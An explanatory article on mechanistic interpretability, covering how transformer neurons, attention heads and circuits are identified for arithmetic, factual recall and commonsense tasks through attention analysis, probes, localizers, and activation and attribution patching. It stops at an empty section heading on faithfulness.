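# Which neurons and attention heads language models use for arithmetic, factual recall and commonsense reasoning

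## What are neurons, attention heads, circuits and reasoning types?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, a stack of similar layers that every prompt passes through in the same order. If the prompt is "27 + 35 =", a good model continues with "62". After "The capital of France is" it produces "Paris", and after "If you drop a glass on a stone floor, it will" it produces "break" or something close. Most people would say that the first prompt calls for calculating, the second for remembering, and the third for knowing how ordinary objects behave. The model runs the same program for all three, and researchers trace its answers back to particular parts of the model to find out whether the same parts produce them all.

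Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this tracing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

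A map of which parts of a model do what would help to predict where the model will fail. A model that answers "62" may have added the numbers or may have met that sum in its training text. The output looks the same either way, but only a model that adds will cope with sums it has never met. A map would also help someone who wants to correct one outdated fact without retraining the whole model. Such editing assumes that knowledge sits in parts that can be changed separately, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls into question. Even a correct map may not be enough for editing, because Barez and colleagues warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a more recent reason for wanting a map. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and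 Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. An overseer can therefore learn less from the written reasoning, and the internal activations matter more.

### From the prompt to the next word

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" makes five tokens in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 on which researchers did much of the early work. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed: 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, several thousand in larger models. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads read the residual stream and add their results to it, and after them its MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") does the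 same. No part overwrites the stream. At the end, the vector at any position is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. From the vector at each position, the head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, often 64 or 128 numbers long. To update the position of "is", the head multiplies the query there with the key at every position up to and including that one, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The table of these weights for every pair of positions is the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights, maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream, and adds it at "is". As Elhage and colleagues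 stress, where a head copies from (query and key) is separate from what it copies (value and output), so two heads with identical attention patterns can carry quite different information.

Only attention heads move information from one token to another. Without them, the prediction after "is" could depend only on that word and its position in the sentence, so it would be the same whether the sentence was about France or Japan. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers can at best reproduce how often one token follows another in the training text.

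The MLP block works on one position at a time. It transforms the vector that the heads have updated and adds the result back to that vector. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mostly move and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it generalises from particular tasks and models.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. It takes the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary (GPT-2 has 50,257). Each result is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest logit, it is the most likely next token.

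### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

Inside an MLP block are the neurons, and each of them does very little. A neuron has an input vector k and an output vector v, and both stay fixed once training is over. The neuron multiplies the current residual stream x with k, and a simple function g, which in many models sets negative numbers to zero, turns the product into the neuron's activation n. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by the activation. For a block with m neurons:

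MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₘvₘ, where nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the block as a sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks, about 37,000 in all. Only the activations change from one prompt to the next, and only a few neurons contribute much for any given token. Newer models such as Llama 3 compute the activation as a product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The activation can then be negative, so that the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector, but the block's output is still a weighted sum.

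A logit can be divided into contributions from individual parts of the model. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector, and the final vector is a sum, so the logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding. Each MLP term is itself a sum over neurons. If u is the vocabulary vector of "Paris", then neuron i, with activation nᵢ and output vector vᵢ, contributes nᵢ(vᵢ · u) to the logit of "Paris".

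Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "Paris" and 0.1 with the vector for "Lyon". The neuron adds 1.5 to the logit for "Paris" and 0.3 to the logit for "Lyon". This raises the "Paris" logit by 1.2 relative to the "Lyon" logit, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" by about 3.3.

The product v · u does not depend on the prompt, so anyone can work out which tokens a neuron favours without running the model. One GPT-2 neuron in the study by Geva and colleagues favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The study also gives a good reason to analyse single neurons, which were easier to interpret than whole MLP blocks. Graduate students looked for common themes among the 30 tokens that each vector favoured most. They could tie 36.7% of the tokens to a theme for single neurons in GPT-2, but only 11.8% for the output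 of a whole MLP block, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Both figures exclude function words and punctuation.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block and again before the logits, by a factor that depends on the entire vector. A neuron's share of a logit is therefore exact only if one treats that factor as a constant, as Ferrando and colleagues do. A larger limitation is that a part's direct contribution to the logit leaves out its effects through other parts. A head in layer 5 might add nothing directly to the logit for "Paris" but supply information that a neuron in layer 20 responds to. That neuron's input mixes everything that earlier parts have added. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) notes that this mixing makes it harder to trace later behaviour to any one neuron. Researchers study such indirect effects by changing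 one part and measuring what happens to the answer.

### Circuits

Researchers draw a model as a graph to show how its parts work together, which a list of important parts would leave out. Each part is a node with an edge to every later part, because a part's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest subgraph that leaves the behaviour unchanged when one ablates everything outside it. Ablating a part means replacing its contribution with zero, an average, or its value on another input. According to the paper, a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model.

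Researchers choose what counts as a node. A coarse node is a whole attention head or a whole MLP block, both of which are called components. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, so it has 234 components. The largest model Li and Subramani examined has 1,188. Nodes can also be single neurons, and the models in that study have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. A third option is to use features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained dictionary identifies. Each feature is meant to represent one concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build circuits out of neurons and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since its activations on "France" and "is" may matter for different reasons.

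The number of edges grows faster than the number of parts. An earlier part can change where a head copies from, through the head's query or key, or what it copies, through its value, so many studies draw three edges from each earlier part to each head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also separates edges by token position. For indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the full graph has about 590,000 edges in the smallest GPT-2 and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

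Many studies report only a circuit's nodes and leave out the edges, as Li and Subramani do. Some describe the circuit for one prompt, while others describe the circuit for a whole task by averaging over hundreds of prompts. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that the definition of a circuit varies across the literature. This variation affects any comparison between kinds of question. If the circuits for sums and for capital cities share half their parts, that overlap means something very different when the parts are a few hundred components than when they are a few hundred thousand neurons.

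### Arithmetic, factual and commonsense as labels

A reasoning type, such as arithmetic, is a label that people put on a group of tasks. Researchers run experiments on the individual tasks rather than on the reasoning type itself. Hanna and colleagues describe a task as a set of prompts, the expected answers, a set of altered prompts that call for different answers, and a measure of success. A common measure is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one.

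The standard arithmetic task is a short sum or product of whole numbers, such as "27 + 35 =", though some studies use word problems. Factual recall usually means completing a relation between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital or a book and its author. Commonsense reasoning uses knowledge that most adults have without having looked it up. Two standard benchmarks are CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday concepts, and PIQA, in which the model chooses the more sensible of two ways to do something physical.

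Researchers group these tasks in different ways. Hanna and colleagues use a scheme from earlier work on language and the brain, in which "formal reasoning" covers both mathematics and logic, and "world knowledge" covers both facts and common sense. Knowing the capital of France and knowing what happens to a dropped glass therefore count as the same type. Li and Subramani put addition and Boolean logic under "algorithmic reasoning" and have no commonsense group. Their "knowledge-intensive" tasks are school science questions from the ARC benchmark, which require both learned facts and everyday understanding. So a study can show that reasoning and knowledge use different parts of a model without showing whether facts and common sense do.

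Single prompts can also be hard to classify. A model could answer the arithmetic prompt "2 + 2 =" from memory. It could do the same for the prompt about the dropped glass if enough sentences in its training text end with a glass breaking. The groups of prompts also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Sums consist of digits and symbols, while commonsense benchmarks often list options under letters and ask for one of the letters. Components that handle digits, or that pick a letter from a list, will therefore be more active on one group than the other, whether or not the reasoning differs.

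### Neurons that fire on unrelated things

Many neurons seem to represent more than one concept. A neuron that fires on apparently unrelated inputs is called polysemantic. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John".

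The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another because their directions overlap, but the interference is rare when the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Cammarata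 argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. Either way, the fact that a neuron fires on both a sum and a capital city does not show whether it serves the same function in both cases or two unrelated ones.

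## What do attention patterns and neuron activations show by themselves?

The simplest way to look for the heads and neurons that produce an answer is to run the model and record what happens inside it, without changing anything. A researcher can then read the attention patterns, list the inputs that make a neuron fire, translate a neuron's output vector into words, or train a small classifier on the activations. These methods take little compute because a single run gives the activations of every head and neuron. But a head or neuron can be active during a sum without affecting the answer.

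### Reading attention patterns

If a head puts most of its weight on "France" when the model reads "The capital of France is", it seems natural to conclude that the head fetches the country. However, a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as on the weights. Suppose that a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "The" and 0.1 on "France", and that their value vectors, once mapped back to the residual stream, have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The sizes of the two contributions are then:

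"The": 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

"France": 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The token with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured this product in BERT, an early Google model, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on a separator marker that appears in every input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little because high weights tended to go with short vectors. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

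A vector's length doesn't fully determine its effect on the answer either. A long vector may raise the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" equally, which leaves the choice between them unchanged, or a later part of the model may cancel it. By the middle layers, the vector at "France" also contains information copied from the words before it, so a head that attends to that position may be using information about those earlier words.

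Attention patterns can also look nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. On the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads could have behaved differently.

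### Attention sinks

In current models, much of the attention goes to a token that carries almost no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, almost 80% of the attention goes there, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

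An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to copy. The first token is a convenient place because its value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, which has the longest value vector in the prompt. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the first token, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

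Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. When they changed one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's activations if they had removed the opening marker. Sinks do not seem to be essential, though, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed them without making the model worse at predicting text. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites evidence that the sink at the first token can carry global information that affects the output.

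Because of attention sinks, similar attention patterns on two types of reasoning can be uninformative. If a head attends mostly to the first token during both a sum and a commonsense question, the most likely explanation is that it does little in either case, not that the two tasks share a mechanism.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the best-known argument about attention weights, "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace claimed that the weights do not explain a model's prediction. They studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. One reason they gave was that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. The other was that they could find very different weights for the same text that produced nearly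 the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, after training and independently of the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would use such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another does not refute the first. On three of the datasets, equal weights on all words worked about as well as learned ones, which made those datasets a poor test of whether attention matters.

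They then tested whether the LSTM's learned attention weights contained useful information by giving them to a much simpler network, which processed each word separately, to predict diabetes from hospital discharge notes. The simpler network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with alternative weights from a network trained to make the same predictions as the LSTM with different attention. For anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals, at 0.932 against 0.931.

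So the attention weights were not arbitrary, but neither side showed that a high weight means a large influence. Inferring influence from weight is even less safe in a transformer, where hundreds of heads write to the same residual stream.

### Strongest inputs and favoured words

To find out what makes a neuron fire, a researcher can run the model on a large collection of texts and list the passages with the highest activations. If the top twenty passages all mention drinks, "drinks" is a reasonable first label. But the list covers only the top of the neuron's range, and if the neuron has two uses, the list may show only one. In newer models, strongly negative activations can also matter. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 63–72% of the neurons specific to English had a negative average activation on English text.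 A method that counts how often a neuron fires positively would miss these neurons.

The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and scores it against the vocabulary as if it were the final vector. Applying it to a neuron's output vector gives the list of top-scoring tokens that Geva and colleagues studied. Researchers can also apply it to the residual stream after each layer. In a hypothetical example, the top-scoring token after "The capital of France is" might be "city" at layer 10 and "Paris" at layer 20, which would suggest that the layers in between supply the answer. The lens misses any effect a component has on the output through later components, so a neuron whose top-scoring tokens look meaningless may still be essential.

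### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the answer to a sum is even. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information. Some researchers have used probes to read the answers to sums from a model's activations.

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe could distinguish arithmetic problems from commonsense questions just by the presence of digits, even in a model that cannot add.

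Probes are also unreliable for picking out individual neurons. A common method penalises the probe for every neuron it uses, so it keeps only a few. When many neurons carry nearly the same information, the choice among them is arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses two models and three sets of questions to re-examine neurons that earlier researchers had linked to false answers. The selected neurons came from groups of highly correlated ones, and the selection was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data, but one neuron in layer 16 recurred across models and datasets.

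### Cognitive Mirrors: probing heads for cognitive functions

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to use a probe to sort attention heads by kind of thinking. The researchers took 750 questions from five benchmarks of mathematical, logical and commonsense reasoning and had GPT-4o break each into simpler subquestions. After human checks, the dataset, CogQA, had 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. Each subquestion has one of eight labels: retrieval (finding information in the prompt), knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making. There is no label for common sense, so a commonsense question becomes a series of steps such as recall and inference.

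For each subquestion, Ma and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over the five most important tokens of the model's answer. They then trained a probe to predict the subquestion's label from these averages. They calculated a head's importance for a function by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the probe's score for that function. This measures how much the probe relies on the head, which may differ from how much the model relies on it. Since answers to calculation steps contain digits, a head that merely responds to digits could score highly for mathematics.

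They selected 59 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as calculation heads and 139 as inference heads. Retrieval heads were mostly in the middle layers, while calculation heads were more often in higher ones. To test the selection, they multiplied the output of the chosen heads by a factor close to zero and compared the result with masking the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that stayed essentially the same.

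| Function tested | Random heads masked | That function's heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8 | 38.4 |
| Calculation | 83.1 | 66.2 |
| Inference | 70.2 | 52.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7 | 4.7 |
| Decision-making | 90.9 | 4.6 |

The heads clearly matter in this model, though much less for calculation than for retrieval. There were exceptions among the other five models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80.1% of calculation answers survived masking the calculation heads, but only 69.7% survived masking random heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking the logical reasoning heads harmed logical reasoning no more than masking random heads did.

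A stricter test is whether masking a function's own heads harms it more than masking another function's heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking the recall heads left 30.3% of recall answers intact, while masking the retrieval heads left 57.6%, as expected if the heads are specialised. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did (33.3% against 38.4% intact), although a second measure of answer similarity showed more damage from masking the recall heads. The evidence that models use different heads for facts in memory and facts in the prompt is therefore good in Qwen3-8B and mixed in Llama-3.1-8B.

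Ma and colleagues also weakened and strengthened heads on ordinary tasks. Masking the calculation heads cut accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 82% to 38% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3-8B. Masking the retrieval heads cut accuracy on 49 reading questions from 57% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. They report no results for random heads on these tasks as a comparison.

Strengthening a head meant shifting its activation towards its average on correctly answered questions and away from its average on incorrectly answered ones. Retrieval accuracy rose in all four models tested, by two to nine questions out of 49. The gain in mathematics was at most two problems in 100. Strengthening the semantic understanding heads helped with mathematics about as much as strengthening the calculation heads, so these small gains are not evidence for a specialised arithmetic mechanism.

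### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method, a localizer, to language models. Their units are not neurons in an MLP block but single numbers in the residual stream after each layer, which makes 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B. They recorded every unit on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked the units by a t-value:

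t = (mean on sentences − mean on made-up words) / standard error of the difference

They then set the top 1% of units to zero. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but after this change it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units left the sentence intact. Across ten models, zeroing even the top 0.125% of units clearly lowered performance on language tests.

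One study looked for units involved in reasoning by comparing hard sums with easy ones. If the selected units supported demanding thought, zeroing them should hurt performance most on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark. Only three of ten models showed this pattern. A localizer, or method for finding such units, for reasoning about other people's beliefs worked in four of ten models.

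*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports more negative results from 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than zeroing random ones. On the mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units did more harm than zeroing the selected ones. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for that reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the mathematics prompts were too narrow, since they covered only addition and subtraction.

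Hanna and colleagues doubt the language result too. They argue that a method based on activation differences is prone to select units with unusually large activations, and some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Setting such a unit to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, which could ruin the model's output even if the unit has nothing to do with language.

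The first half of this objection is weaker than it looks, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies its standard error by 20, so the t-value stays the same. The second half is harder to dismiss, and a comparison with random units does not answer it, because a random 1% of units will rarely include any of the few outliers.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, partly answer the concern that the localizer simply picks outliers, but only for grammar. When they compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, the method selected largely the same units from two halves of the data, with overlaps of 63–95%. They then took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If the method simply picked outliers, the two halves should again have agreed, but the overlap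 fell to 1.03%, about what would be expected by chance. Replacing the selected units' activations with an average, a gentler change than setting them to zero, also did more harm than doing the same to random units. Outliers are therefore unlikely to explain the grammar results, but this doesn't show that the localizer works for mathematics.

### Candidates for testing

Observation is most useful for deciding what to test. Recording all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes one run per prompt, while removing them one at a time takes another 1,024. A probe or a localizer can narrow the heads to a few dozen candidates. Such a shortlist will include parts that are active but irrelevant, which later tests can rule out. It will also omit some parts that matter, such as neurons with negative activations, and tests restricted to the shortlist will miss them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges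 in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) describe the localizer's results for reasoning as mixed. Instead of using a shortlist, they estimate for every neuron how much the answer would change if its activation came from a different prompt, a method based on activation patching.

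## How do interventions find the parts that produce an answer?

In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and measure the effect on the answer. This distinguishes the parts that affect the answer from those that are only active while the model produces it. Researchers found nearly all the known circuits for arithmetic, factual recall and commonsense reasoning using one intervention, activation patching, or faster approximations of it.

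### Activation patching, step by step

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that do arithmetic. Take the clean prompt "226 - 68 =", with the answer 158, and the corrupted prompt "21 + 17 =", with the answer 38. Both have four tokens, so their positions match, and each answer is a single token. The procedure is:

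1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the activation of every attention head and MLP block at every position.
2. Run the model on "226 - 68 =" and record the probabilities of "158" and "38".
3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but replace the activation of one head or MLP block, at one position, with the stored value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the two probabilities again.
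5. Repeat for every other head, MLP block and position, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Changing one part of the model also changes what later layers compute, so the measured effect includes both the part's direct contribution to the logits and its indirect effect through other parts.

Nikankin and colleagues took their effect score from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. If P is a probability before the patch and P* is the same probability after it, the score for this pair is:

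effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose that patching one MLP block lowers the probability of "158" from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of "38" from 0.01 to 0.03. The rise for "38" is divided by its old probability, giving 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. The fall for "158" is divided by its new probability, giving 0.40 / 0.40 = 1. The score is the average of the two, 1.5. Doubling the probability of "38" therefore adds as much to the score as halving that of "158".

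Relative changes can be misleading when the starting probability is tiny. If the probability of "38" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 while that of "158" stays at 0.80, the score is 4.5, although the model's predictions have hardly changed. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis with differences in log probability, which exaggerate such changes less, and reached the same conclusions. Many newer studies instead use the difference between the two answers' logits.

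The prompts in the example differ in both the numbers and the operation. The choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can find, so Stolfo and colleagues changed only the numbers in some experiments and only the operation in others.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every part and every prompt, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons or millions of edges. Attribution patching estimates every part's effect at once.

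Let M be the answer score, such as the logit of "158" minus the logit of "38". Let a be a part's activation on the clean prompt and a + δ its activation on the corrupted one. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with each number in a. If M were a straight line between the two activations, the rate at the start would hold all the way, so:

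M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradients for every part at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass replace thousands of runs. If a part's activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and M falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2.

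The estimate fails when M is not a linear function of the activation. Suppose that M equals the activation up to 4 and stays at 4 for anything higher. The activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. M is flat at 6, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0, but the true effect is −4. The estimate can also be too small for an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token, because small changes to the head's scores barely change its weights.

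The size of these errors varies a good deal in practice. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error on newer models. It averaged the error over the five parts with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. It also tested a correction that adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. The table gives the error before and after applying the correction in five small steps.

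| Model | Indirect objects: estimate | Indirect objects: corrected | Factual recall: estimate | Factual recall: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 18.0 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 2.9 | 41.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 6.6 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 53.2 | 48.7 |

The errors for factual recall are about three times as large, and the correction removes much less of them. Part of the reason may be that the corrupted prompts for factual recall replaced one word with a random token, whereas those for indirect objects swapped one name for another. But a task about comparing years also used random tokens, and its error in Llama-3.1-8B was 19.5%. A study that uses only attribution patching to compare kinds of question may therefore identify the parts used for factual recall less accurately than those used for other kinds.

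These errors can change which parts are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, a layer-4 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th among the heads by its true effect on the indirect-object task, but 27th by its estimated effect. A circuit of the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have left it out. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch, rather than to the patched part itself. This explains why earlier corrections that considered only the patched part's own activation function did not work well. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead patch a few parts exactly, learn how the estimates tend to err, and adjust the estimates for the rest. They also caution that accurate scores for single parts do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

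### EAP-IG and RelP

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to edges. An edge from part u to part v is what v receives from u, so corrupting it changes the input to v while every other part still receives u's clean output. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting an edge by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the parts are heads and MLP blocks.

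Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat responses by borrowing integrated gradients, an older method for measuring the importance of a network's inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ᵥL( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, x and x′ are the token embeddings of those prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L (usually the negative of the answer score) at v's input. The blends exist only as vectors, because no text lies halfway between "226" and "21". Hanna and colleagues used m = 5.

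The flat example shows why averaging helps. If the blends move the activation evenly from 0 to 6, the five points are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6. The slope of M is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.6. Multiplying this by the change of −6 gives −3.6, close to the true effect of −4.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG matched or beat those from EAP at reproducing the model's behaviour. The gap was largest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP needed a circuit of about 1,000 edges to reproduce any of the behaviour. EAP-IG improved on EAP by ranking the few most important edges better, though the total error in its scores was not consistently lower. On the indirect-object task, both methods did clearly worse than exact activation patching when they used the difference in logits as the answer score.

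EAP-IG has become the usual choice for large comparisons, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default.

Relevance patching, introduced by Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) in *RelP*, also multiplies the change in activation by a second number, but computes that number with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of an ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the answer score and divides it among the parts of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the input, keeping the total the same at each layer. RelP needs one backward pass while EAP-IG needs several, and the two methods often pick different parts. Arora and colleagues used RelP for their neuron circuits.

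### From a ranking to a circuit

Researchers turn a ranking of edges into a circuit by choosing a cutoff. The simplest rule is to keep the edges with the highest absolute scores. This includes edges that work against the right answer, which are as much a part of the mechanism as those that favour it. Hanna and colleagues instead built circuits by a greedy search, adding one edge at a time, and then deleted every node with no incoming or no outgoing edges, because such a node cannot carry information from the prompt to the answer. With EAP's scores on verb agreement, this step deleted the entire circuit at sizes of 100 and 200 edges.

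The scores have no natural gap separating a circuit's edges from the rest, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports results for three cutoffs: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit that keeps more than 85% of the model's performance.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) tests edges one at a time instead of ranking them. It starts with the full graph and removes each edge whose absence keeps the model's performance within a set tolerance. ACDC is slower, but it tests each edge with the earlier removals already in place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size in small models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%.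 EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be comparably faithful, so its circuits may contain many edges that the task doesn't need.

### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

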